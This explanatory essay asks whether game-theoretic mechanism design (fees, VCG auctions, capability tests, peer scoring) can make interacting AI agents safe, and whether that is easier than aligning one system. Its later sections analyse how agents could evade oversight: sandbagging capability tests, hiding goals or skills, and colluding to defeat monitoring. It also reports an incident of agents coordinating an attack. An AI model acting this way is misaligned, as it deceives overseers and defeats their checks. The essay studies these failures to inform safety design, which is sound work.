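# Can Game-Theoretic Design Make Many Interacting AI Systems Safe, and Is That Easier Than Aligning One?

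## Games, rules and alignment: what the question asks

Game theory is the study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Mechanism design takes on the reverse problem of finding rules under which self-interested parties will bring about an outcome the designer wants. Economists developed both for people and firms, for example to work out how to run an auction or pay for a public road. AI researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal rather than only answering questions.

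Game-theoretic design appeals to people worried about AI safety because nobody yet knows how to make sure that an advanced AI system has the goals its makers intended. Courts, markets and tax offices get tolerable behaviour from people whose motives are mixed or bad, and perhaps well-chosen rules could do the same for AI systems.

### A game, and a fee that changes it

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention a small nuisance that AI assistants could cause. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. Suppose that two people in a small town each have such an assistant. Each assistant can book one table or book everything it can get, and it chooses without knowing what the other will do. That is a game. Its payoffs are numbers that measure how well each result serves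 the goal an assistant pursues. They might look like this, with the first assistant's payoff written first:

| | Second books one | Second books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **First books one** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First books everything** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both assistants hold back, both users eat well. If only one holds back, its user gets no table and the other user gets the best one. If both grab tables, each user gets whatever the other assistant missed.

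If the second assistant books one table, the first gets 3 by also booking one and 5 by grabbing. If the second grabs, the first gets 0 by booking one and 1 by grabbing. Grabbing pays more either way, and the second assistant faces the same payoffs, so both grab and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had booked one table. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. It is the simplest case of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

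Now let the booking platform charge 3 points to any assistant that takes more than one table.

| | Second books one | Second books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **First books one** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First books everything** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Booking one table is now the better choice whatever the other assistant does. It gives 3 rather than 2 if the other also books one, and 0 rather than −2 if it doesn't. In the only equilibrium, both assistants book one table and get 3 each, so neither pays the fee. The platform changed the consequences of each choice and left the assistants' goals as they were, which is a simple case of mechanism design.

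The fee has to exceed 2, which is what an assistant gains by grabbing when the other holds back. At 1.5, an assistant still gains by grabbing if the other holds back, so the game can settle into an equilibrium where one assistant grabs and pays the fee while the other's user goes without dinner. If the platform catches only half of the offenders, an assistant that cares about its average result will treat a fee of 3 as a fee of 1.5, so the platform would have to charge more than 4.

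The platform also has to recognise two bookings under different names as the work of one assistant, and it has to be able to collect. More generally, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of a Cooperative AI Foundation curriculum, says that mechanism design works from the top down and assumes a designer with enough control over the agents' surroundings to set the rules. Whoever has that control may not want to use it this way. A platform that earned a commission on every booking, cancelled or not, might be happy with the first table. Sometimes a group can do the designer's work informally. The same curriculum gives the example of two prisoners from a criminal community that despises anyone who confesses. Each has a selfish reason to stay silent, because the community will punish anyone who confesses.

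### Acting alone and acting by agreement

The booking game belongs to non-cooperative game theory, in which each party chooses alone and promises are binding only if the rules enforce them. Cooperative game theory assumes that groups can make binding agreements, and studies which groups will form and how they should divide their joint gains. The names are slightly misleading, because the difference doesn't depend on how kind the parties are. Two selfish assistants that could sign an enforceable contract would agree to book one table each, raising their total payoff from 2 to 6 without any fee. Proposed ways to divide such gains include the core (the divisions under which no subgroup could do better by leaving) and the Shapley value (a share based on what each party adds).

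A binding agreement serves the parties to it, but it can harm others. The restaurants lose money on every table that an assistant cancels at the last minute, yet they are not players in the game above. With a contract, the two assistants could also agree to book every table in town and resell them to everyone else. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that games of pure conflict almost never occur with more than two players, because a third player usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". When the players include both AI agents and people, the agents could cooperate against the people.

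### Aligning one system

An AI system is aligned when its goals match what its principals, the people it acts for, want. This is hard to achieve at several stages. First, people struggle to write down what they want. For example, an instruction to find the best possible dinner does not rule out reserving the whole town. Dafoe and colleagues note that machine-learning systems have a well-documented tendency to solve problems in ways nobody wanted. Even a perfect description would not be enough, because developers do not install goals directly. They reward behaviour during training, and different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system trained on users' approval may come to aim at helping users or at pleasing them, and the two goals lead to different actions only when the truth is unwelcome. Testing may not reveal which goal the system has learned. Testers see what a system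 does only in the situations they thought to try, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well in all of them, by luck or because it recognises a test. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called the safe and ethical behaviour of even one advanced system "far from solved", and in November 2026 Bariach and Law's *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* still described the alignment of a single family of models as unsolved.

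Dafoe and colleagues separate this "vertical" problem, in which one clear principal stands above a machine, from the "horizontal" problem of getting along among several principals whose preferences all count. Research on the horizontal problem takes the agents' basic preferences as given, which looks like a way to avoid having to solve the vertical one. The booking platform's designers didn't ask why the assistants wanted tables or try to make them want fewer. If rules can work like that in general, developers could fail at alignment at least some of the time without making the systems unsafe. But the platform's designers did need to know that the assistants would want to avoid losing 3 points.

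### What "safe" could mean for many agents

The least demanding sense of "safe" is that the agents cause no catastrophe, meaning a disaster from which people could not recover. A second sense is high welfare. Economists usually measure welfare by adding up everyone's payoffs, but one can also look only at the payoff of whoever does worst. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean the degree to which a group of agents achieve their objectives, not well-being, so high welfare need not be good for anyone else if those objectives are bad. The third sense is that humans keep control. In practice, that is roughly what Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call oversight in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government: the responsible people can see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in.

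*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold items on behalf of 69 employees, and no human intervened in the haggling. In some runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. The same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent in one simulated run and $65 with the stronger agent in another.

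Nothing catastrophic happened, and total welfare did not obviously fall, since a higher price for the bike just moves $27 from buyer to seller. But the people with weaker agents got worse deals, and in a survey afterwards they rated the fairness of those deals almost exactly as the others rated theirs. Someone who cannot tell that their agent is being outnegotiated has no reason to replace it, so these people had less control over the result than it seemed.

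The opposite trade is also possible. Reid and colleagues found that firms tightly script their customer-facing agents to stay in control, giving up some of the agents' ability to solve customers' problems.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but their actions don't fit together. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention for letting an ambulance through (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian one (pull to the left). Either convention works if everyone follows it. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. These are old models, and the researchers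 expect this kind of failure to fade as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another.

They do not expect the same of conflict, because more capable agents may just be better at pursuing the selfish option. Conflict is their word for any failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. An outcome counts as conflict if some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as an overfished lake or two assistants that both grab every table.

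Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted, as when firms fix prices at their customers' expense. Collusion between AI systems would also undermine several safety proposals, which have one system check or argue against another and fail if the two work together. Unwanted cooperation on a large scale has already happened. In July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack another AI company.

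The remedies for conflict and collusion work against each other. Agents that can talk freely and make binding promises will find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but also to form a cartel.

### From auctions to AI agents

The field's central definition, of a mechanism, came from the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. A mechanism is a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Auctions and votes are examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this history in *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), written for the year Hurwicz shared the economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility, which holds when honesty and obedience are each participant's best choice. In 1977 Maskin worked out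 when a designer can make every equilibrium of a game a good one. From 1979, Myerson gave the most general form of a result that lets designers search only among mechanisms in which people report truthfully.

Computer scientists took up these tools in the 1990s and early 2000s, when research on systems of many agents turned from simulation to practical problems such as auctions, trading and negotiation. But the famous successes of the following years were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. In their 2020 agenda for "cooperative AI", they tried to redirect research towards games in which both sides can gain. Part of the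 agenda takes what they call the planner's perspective, which applies Hurwicz's question to populations that include machines. The researcher looks for policies and institutions that raise the welfare of the whole population instead of improving a single agent.

The use of AI agents is growing fast. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of some 177,000 software tools for agents, found that tools which change something in the outside world, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months.

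Interaction between agents is more uneven. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that they rarely connect their agents on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent splits a job among several other agents. Consumers' agents had also begun to use companies' services as customers. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 active agents and 19.6 million comments on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, between late January and early October 2026. By the end of that period, only a few tens of new agents were joining in each day.

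Who could act as the designer depends on the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can reprogram its own agents but not a stranger's, so people would most like to rely on rules for the agents they can't reprogram.

The case for using game-theoretic design to make AI systems safe rests on the claim that good enough rules can guarantee good outcomes whatever the agents want. Sceptics reply that making this guarantee hold for real AI systems would be no easier than alignment, because the designer would have to learn enough about the systems' goals, monitor their behaviour, break up their cartels and enforce penalties.

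## What mechanism design can guarantee, and on what assumptions

A familiar way to split a cake between two greedy people is to let one cut and the other choose. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to argue that good rules could help achieve alignment. In its example, two AI agents each want as much cake as possible, while their human host wants equal halves. The agent that cuts knows the other will take the larger piece, so it cuts as evenly as it can, and the host gets an equal split even though neither agent cares about equality.

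The host's job is easy because both agents want the same thing and the host knows what it is. A designer usually doesn't know how much each agent wants the things the designer is allocating, and an agent may lie if asked. The main theorems of mechanism design deal with this problem.

### One block of computing time

Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, want the same block of time on a computing cluster. The block is worth 10 credits to A, 7 to B and 3 to C, and each agent knows only its own value. The cluster's owner wants to give the block to the agent that values it most.

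If the owner gives the block for free to the agent that reports the highest value, every agent will exaggerate. If the winner pays its own bid, A will bid less than 10, because it would gain nothing by winning at 10. A will decide how much less by guessing B's bid, and if it guesses too low, B gets the block.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a different rule, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their true values, A wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. A can't lower this price by bidding less, since B's bid sets it. B could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something it values at 7. Bidding honestly is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the other agents do. Dominance is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium, because an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't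 need to predict what the others will do.

### The general rule, and why honesty pays

In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a rule of the same kind for public projects such as bridges. The general version is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Every agent reports a value for every possible outcome, and the designer picks the outcome x with the highest total reported value.

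Write vᵢ(x) for agent i's true value for outcome x, and W₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that all the other agents report for x. Write Hᵢ for the highest total that the others could have had without agent i, which is the largest value of W₋ᵢ over all possible outcomes. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = Hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(x).

This is the loss in reported value that i's presence causes the others. Without A, B would get the block of computing time, and the others' total value would be 7. With A, their total is 0, so A pays 7. B and C pay nothing, because A gets the block whether or not they take part.

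Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves in a few lines that honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. After paying, agent i is left with

vᵢ(x) − pᵢ = vᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x) − Hᵢ.

Agent i can't affect Hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, so it does best if the designer picks the x that maximises vᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x). The designer picks the x that maximises i's *reported* value plus W₋ᵢ(x). If i reports the truth, these two sums are the same, so the designer picks the best outcome for i. A lie can at best lead to an equally good outcome. This holds even if the other agents lie.

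People who hope that rules could make misaligned agents safe have this sort of result in mind. The payment gives a selfish agent a reason to act as if it wanted the highest total value for everyone. Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism based on direct reports in which honesty is dominant, the outcome always has the highest total value, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. A designer who wants all three properties therefore has to accept VCG's weaknesses too.

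### Why asking for reports is enough

Under the revelation principle, any outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium can also come from a mechanism in which agents simply report their types (their private facts, such as values) and honesty is an equilibrium. A more elaborate mechanism, such as haggling or several rounds of offers, therefore can't give the owner a better equilibrium outcome than the best mechanism of this kind.

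In the auction where the winner pays its own bid, if the three agents' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, there is an equilibrium in which each agent bids two-thirds of its value. An agent that values the block at 9 bids 6. The owner could instead ask for values and have a program bid two-thirds of each reported value. If the agent reports 9, the program will bid 6 for it, and if it reports 6, the program will bid 4. But the agent could have bid 4 in the original auction and had no reason to, so it has no reason to report 6 now.

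The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches the general proof, which works the same way. Suppose that in some equilibrium of the old mechanism, an agent of type t sends the message m(t). In the new mechanism, an agent that reports type t′ gets the outcome it would have got by sending m(t′) in the old one. If an agent of type t could do better by reporting t′, it could also have done better by sending m(t′) instead of m(t) in the old mechanism, so the original messages would not have been an equilibrium.

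The principle narrows the search for good rules and makes impossibility results much stronger. If no mechanism in which participants report honestly can achieve some goal in equilibrium, then no auction, vote or negotiation can either.

### Breaking the example

VCG can still go wrong when the situation differs from the one in the proof. The computing-time auction is simple enough to show how.

Suppose that B agrees to bid 0. A still wins, but the second-highest bid is now C's, so A pays 3 instead of 7, and A and B have 4 credits to share. The deal costs B nothing, since it would have lost anyway, and B can't gain by breaking it, because outbidding A would still cost 10. The proof assumes that only one agent changes its report while the others stay fixed, so it doesn't cover agents that change their reports together.

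Only the owner loses from that deal, but with several goods for sale, colluders can also win them from a bidder who values them more. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single licence. Two smaller bidders each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion. Honest bids would give the pair to the large bidder. But if both small bidders bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because the other small bid alone matches the large one, so neither small bidder appears to deprive anyone else of value. The licences then create $1 billion of value instead of $2 billion.

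A single agent can do the same by pretending to be several. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example that carries over to two blocks of computing time. Suppose A now values each block at 7 and the pair at 14, while B needs both blocks for one long job and values the pair at 12. Under its own name, A wins both blocks and pays 12. If A enters under two names, each bidding 7 for a different block, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, and A gets both blocks for 10.

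An agent gains nothing by bidding under extra names in the auction of a single block, since another bid can only raise the price. The same is true under VCG when the blocks are identical and each further block is worth no more to an agent than the one before. But Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several goods can always make false names unprofitable and always give the goods to those who value them most, so the designer has to check identities or accept an inefficient allocation in some cases.

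Next, suppose that B cares less about credits than the owner assumes. If it cares half as much, it will bid 14 for the block, which is worth 7 to it. It will win, pay 10, and come out ahead, because it counts that payment as a loss of only 5. If B doesn't care about credits at all, it might as well bid the largest number the system accepts. The auction then favours the agents that care least about paying.

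The owner can also cheat. After seeing bids of 10 and 7, it could tell A that the second-highest bid was 9. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out that a winner cannot detect this, because a competitor could have bid that much. It quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Sellers can also have an accomplice bid against the real buyers, called shill bidding. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites a 2020 estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills. If A expects either kind of cheating, it will bid less than 10, and the owner will no longer learn A's true value.

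Akbarpour and Li found that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue and charges only the winner can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it takes a single round, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the seller has no incentive to cheat undetected. An auction with rising prices has the last two but takes more than one round. The owner hears B drop out at 7 and never learns that A would have gone to 10. The owner could invent a higher bid, but then A might drop out too and leave the block unsold. Asking for reports is therefore not always enough when designers might cheat, because it can be better if they know less.

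Finally, an agent could ignore the auction and take the computing time, for example through a security hole. C would get 3 instead of 0, B would get 7 instead of 0, and A would save the 7 it would have paid. To deter all three, the penalty has to exceed 7, and like the booking fee, it has to be higher still if some offenders aren't caught. The VCG proof doesn't cover theft, because it only compares honest reports with dishonest ones.

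### Six assumptions

The guarantee therefore depends on conditions that the payment formula can't bring about:

1. Agents respond to incentives. Each agent has stable preferences, cares about payments as much as the designer thinks, and is able to work out what serves it best. Zhang and colleagues build this in when they assume that AI agents will maximise the objectives they acquired in training.
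2. Agents act independently. They don't coordinate their reports or pay one another for favours.
3. The designer can observe what matters. The owner sees the bids, but perhaps not what the winner does with the computing time. A ban on running malware is useful only if the owner can recognise malware, and no contract lists every harmful use in advance.
4. Someone enforces the rules. This applies to the agents, which must not be able to take what they haven't won, and to the designer, who must not be able to change the price afterwards.
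5. The set of players is fixed. Each agent has one identity, and agents don't merge or split to get a better price. If two of Ausubel and Milgrom's bidders would win a licence each for nothing but would have to pay $2 billion as one company, they will merge only if the merger creates more than $2 billion of extra value.
6. The designer's objective is the right one. VCG maximises total value to the agents that submit reports. If A wants the block in order to send out scam emails, its 10 credits count exactly as much as they would for medical research, and the people who receive the emails don't get a bid.

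*Shill-Proof Auctions* observes that auction theory has largely left collusion and cheating by sellers to enforcement outside the model. That is a reasonable simplification in an economy with courts and competition authorities. For AI agents, someone has to show that such enforcement exists and works.

If assumption 6 fails, the mechanism can work perfectly and still produce a bad outcome, whereas if any other assumption fails, the designer may not get the intended outcome.

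### Limits that remain when everything works

Suppose that all six assumptions hold and the agents are perfectly rational. Designers still can't have everything they might want.

VCG relies on payments, and much less is possible without them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if agents rank three or more options, and each option can win under some set of rankings, then honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only under a dictatorship, where one agent chosen in advance always gets its favourite. Under any other rule, an agent can sometimes gain by lying, as when a voter whose favourite has no chance votes for its second choice. The result applies when agents can have any ranking, and rules without payments can do better when the possible rankings are limited. But if nothing the designer can give or take away matters to an AI agent, the designer has no way to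 pay it and faces the same limits as any rule without payments.

Payments don't let the designer pursue every goal either. Nisan presents a theorem by Roberts that applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may value them in any way. In such cases, the only rules that make honesty dominant are those that maximise a weighted total of the agents' values, plus any fixed bonuses the designer gives to particular outcomes. The designer can therefore exclude dangerous outcomes or give safe ones a bonus, but can't in general choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent. More is possible when a single number describes what each agent wants, as in the auction of one block.

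The payments often fail to balance, too. Suppose A, B and C consider buying a dataset together. It costs 10 credits and is worth 5, 4 and 3 to them, so they should buy it. For a shared purchase like this, VCG charges each agent the cost minus what the dataset is worth to the others. A pays 3, B pays 2 and C pays 1, so somebody else has to cover the remaining 4 credits. An auction leaves a surplus instead if the agents own the cluster jointly, and they have to do something with the 7 credits that A pays. If they split the money equally, B can raise its own share by bidding 9 instead of 7.

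In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget. Their mechanism makes honesty the best choice only on average, and only if the other agents are honest too. Some agents would rather not take part, so participation has to be compulsory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if participation is voluntary and everyone has to agree, the chance of funding a shared project falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may help explain why English villages drained their marshes much earlier than French ones, where such decisions had to be unanimous.

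Even two agents can miss a deal that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, and either might value it more, no mechanism can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values it more without forcing someone to take part or paying a subsidy. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and the agents name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, a seller with a value of 6 asks for 7, and a buyer with a value of 7.5 offers 6, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 1.5 in total. Overall, the agents capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, and no other voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism would do better. VCG would bring about every worthwhile trade, but in this example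 the buyer would pay 6 and the seller would receive 7.5, so the designer would have to cover the difference of 1.5.

Missed trades and subsidies are fairly mild problems for safety. They make a system less efficient or more expensive to run, which most people would accept to avoid a disaster. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is more worrying because it applies when the designer can't pay or fine the agents.

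### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

Another gap in the guarantee is that honest bidding is not the only equilibrium of the computing-time auction. Suppose that C bids 20 while A and B bid 0. C wins and pays nothing. A or B would have to pay 20 to get the block, so neither can gain by changing its bid. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the block goes to the agent that values it least.

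Bidding 10 is never worse for A than bidding 0, which is a strong argument for mechanisms with dominant strategies. But as long as C bids 20, both bids give A the same payoff, so an agent that learns from experience could stay at 0 indefinitely. Saijo, Sjostrom and Yamato warn in *Secure implementation* (2007) that many mechanisms in which honesty is dominant also have equilibria with the wrong outcome. They also report that very few people revealed their true values in experiments with some of these mechanisms. They propose requiring both that honesty is dominant and that every Nash equilibrium leads to the right outcome, although fewer goals meet this stricter standard.

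Without dominant strategies, a game can have many equilibria with very different outcomes. The trading game with simultaneous prices has infinitely many, with outcomes ranging from the best that any mechanism could achieve to no gains from trade.

Showing that a good equilibrium exists therefore doesn't show that every equilibrium is good. Nisan's definition of success requires only that a good one exist, and the revelation principle guarantees no more than that. This may be enough for someone running an ordinary market, who can explain the rules, recommend honesty and fix problems as they come up. A safety guarantee requires every equilibrium to be acceptable, because the designer can't count on misaligned agents to settle on the intended one.

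Maskin describes implementation theory as the study of when a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones the designer wants. In 1977 he found that such a mechanism can exist only if the designer's goal satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If the designer wants an outcome, and the agents' preferences then change without making it look worse to anyone compared with any alternative, the designer must still want it. This is necessary because agents who didn't want to deviate before still don't, so the old equilibrium survives and produces the same outcome. With at least three agents, monotonicity is sufficient when combined with "no veto power", which means that the designer must want any outcome that all agents but one rank first.

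The second condition, no veto power, is a problem for AI safety because it requires the designer to count a dangerous outcome as good if two of three agents rank it first. The condition isn't necessary, so a designer who rejects it may still succeed, but Maskin's theorem no longer guarantees success. The designer could also remove the dangerous outcome from the list of allowed outcomes, but that helps only if the agents can't bring it about some other way. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend the theory to AI agents with unknown goals and abilities. Their general framework still assumes that the designer keeps to the rules, and they leave a robust guarantee about every equilibrium to future work.

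## Rewards for agents whose goals are unknown

In the computing-time auction, the only thing the designer didn't know about the agents was how much the block was worth to them. In September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published the fullest attempt yet to apply mechanism design to AI, and they assume that the designer knows much less.

The designer doesn't know the agent's preferences, because training shapes them only indirectly. It also doesn't know the agent's capabilities, meaning the actions the agent can carry out and the information it has. Unlike a bidder, who is finished after sending a bid, an AI agent answers the designer's questions, may learn something new, and then does the job.

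By "preferences", Bergemann and colleagues mean either whatever training has reinforced or, more loosely, a pattern of choices stable enough to be described as pursuing a goal. Both definitions require the agent to respond to rewards, and whether it does is an empirical question. The designer sets a reward for each action, which can depend on what the agent reported. A reward of minus infinity effectively bans the action. "Report" is also defined broadly, covering test scores, behaviour during training, a record from a trial period, and a proposed action that awaits approval. An AI company that gives a model more access after a good test result is therefore running a mechanism, and the model could in principle choose its access by choosing its score.

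### Hiding a skill and faking one

A model that can write working malware can deliberately fail a test of that ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model without the ability can't pass. In the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent of one type can likewise pass itself off as another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can. This requirement rarely stops an agent from hiding its goals, because a misaligned agent can usually give the answers that an aligned one would give.

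The revelation principle still holds, but after reporting its type, the agent also receives a recommended plan. The rules must make it best for the agent to both report honestly and follow the plan. These requirements must be met together because an agent could otherwise claim to be weak, receive the lenient rules meant for weak agents, and then use the skill it hid.

Better tests can't always solve this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a stronger agent reproduces a weaker agent's behaviour exactly, no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can tell them apart. The designer then has to ensure that the stronger agent doesn't benefit from hiding its strength.

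### When capability tests help

Bergemann and colleagues study sandbagging in a simple model that can be read as one about spending. Each job needs between 0 and 100 credits, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent learns how much a job needs. The agent prefers to spend a fixed amount more than necessary, and this excess is its bias. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and what the job needs. The agent's capability is the most it can spend. After a capability test, the owner sets a cap on spending.

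If the owner knew the bias, the best cap would be 100 minus the bias, provided the agent could spend that much. The cap is 90 for an agent that overspends by 10. It affects only jobs that need more than 80, which need 90 on average.

Now compare two possible worlds, each with a weaker and a stronger agent.

| | Most it can spend | Bias | Best cap if the owner knew the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1, weaker agent** | 90 | 14 | 86 |
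| **World 1, stronger agent** | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| **World 2, weaker agent** | 80 | 22 | 78 |
| **World 2, stronger agent** | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In world 1, the stronger agent is less biased and gets the looser cap of 90, so it has no reason to hide its ability. The weaker agent would like that cap too but can't pass the test for it. The owner does as well as if it knew both agents' biases.

In world 2, the stronger agent can fail the harder test on purpose and get a cap of 78 instead of 70. To prevent this, the owner must never tighten the cap as scores rise. The owner's best option is then to give both agents the same cap (about 74 if they are equally common), which requires no test. Bergemann and colleagues prove in general that, with caps of this kind, evaluations screen out misalignment when more capable models are less biased and are useless when more capable models are more biased.

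The value of testing therefore depends on how bias changes with capability. The model assumes that the owner knows this relationship, but in practice it is one of the main points of disagreement. An owner who expects world 1 but is in world 2 will give the loosest cap to the most biased agent.

Aligned agents can also have a reason to hide how capable they are. In a game in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans can't tell whether a highly capable AI is aligned, so they halt any AI they know to be highly capable because the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. For instance, if an aligned AI brings a benefit of 1, a misaligned one does a harm of 10, and the chance of misalignment is 20%, the expected result of letting the AI run is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If hiding takes little effort and usually works, both kinds of AI hide, so humans who catch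 an AI hiding learn nothing about its goals.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider agents that can all do everything and differ only in bias, so any agent can make any claim about itself. They find that as long as the biases aren't too large, no menu of permissions does better than a single cap for everyone. If half the agents overspend by 10 and half by 30, the best cap is about 78, and asking the agents about their goals doesn't improve the outcome. An owner who wants to learn more needs another source of information, which other agents may provide.

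### Scoring agents against each other

Suppose two AI agents inspect software before its release. Half of all releases are safe, and neither agent finds a problem in them. If there is a flaw, exactly one agent finds it, and each is equally likely to do so. An agent that found nothing is a high type, and an agent that found a flaw is a low type. Both agents want every release to go ahead, but the human wants only the safe ones released, which are those where both agents are high types.

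The numbers here come from an example by Bergemann and colleagues. Their mechanism uses the different beliefs that each type has about the other agent. A high type thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other is also high. A low type is certain that the other is high, because at most one agent finds the flaw. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. The forecast's score is twice the probability it gave to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

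| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high type expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. A low type gets 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Each type therefore gains 2/9 by being honest.

The agents still want the software released, so the designer subtracts from each agent's reward exactly what a release is worth to that agent. The designer also bans every action except the recommended one. Only the score then influences the agents' reports, and the human gets the right decision every time.

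In general, with at least two agents and a finite number of types, this method can implement any rule that the agents are physically able to carry out, as long as different types have different beliefs about the other agents and the designer multiplies the score by a large enough number. Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a benchmark in the spirit of a 1988 result by the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who showed that when bidders' values are correlated, a seller can use bets on the other bidders' reports to take the whole gain from trade.

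Economists have mostly treated the Crémer-McLean result as a warning about its assumptions, because real auctions don't work the way it predicts. One reason is the size of the bets. The multiplier has to be at least the most an agent could otherwise gain by lying, divided by the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. In the software example the squared distance is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9, so if an agent could gain 10 by lying, a multiplier of 45 would be enough. If the types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the multiplier would have to be at least 50,000.

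Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that they need rewards to be free and unbounded, and argue that this is more plausible with AI. During training, a reward is a number that the designer can freely increase. But a deployed agent would have to receive something that serves its goals, such as money, computing time or wider permissions, and these are neither free nor unlimited. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) allows for rewards that are not free to the designer. Banning every action except the recommended one is also a strong assumption, because a designer who can reliably do that already has a great deal of control and mainly lacks the knowledge of what to recommend.

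The designer must also know what each type believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this and would like mechanisms that depend less on such details. They add that current AI systems may not have sophisticated beliefs about one another.

The requirement that types differ in their beliefs matters most for alignment. If an aligned model and a misaligned one learned from the same data and have the same expectations of other agents, their forecasts will be identical, and no score can separate them, however large the multiplier. Peer scoring detects differences in beliefs, so it reveals agents' goals only if agents with different goals also have different beliefs.

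Tian points out that when types vary continuously, the gain from a small lie can be proportional to its size, while the scoring penalty grows only with the square of its size. If a lie of size x gains the agent x and incurs a penalty of 1,000x², the agent benefits from any lie smaller than 0.001. A larger multiplier makes the range of beneficial lies smaller but never eliminates it, which is tolerable if small lies do little harm.

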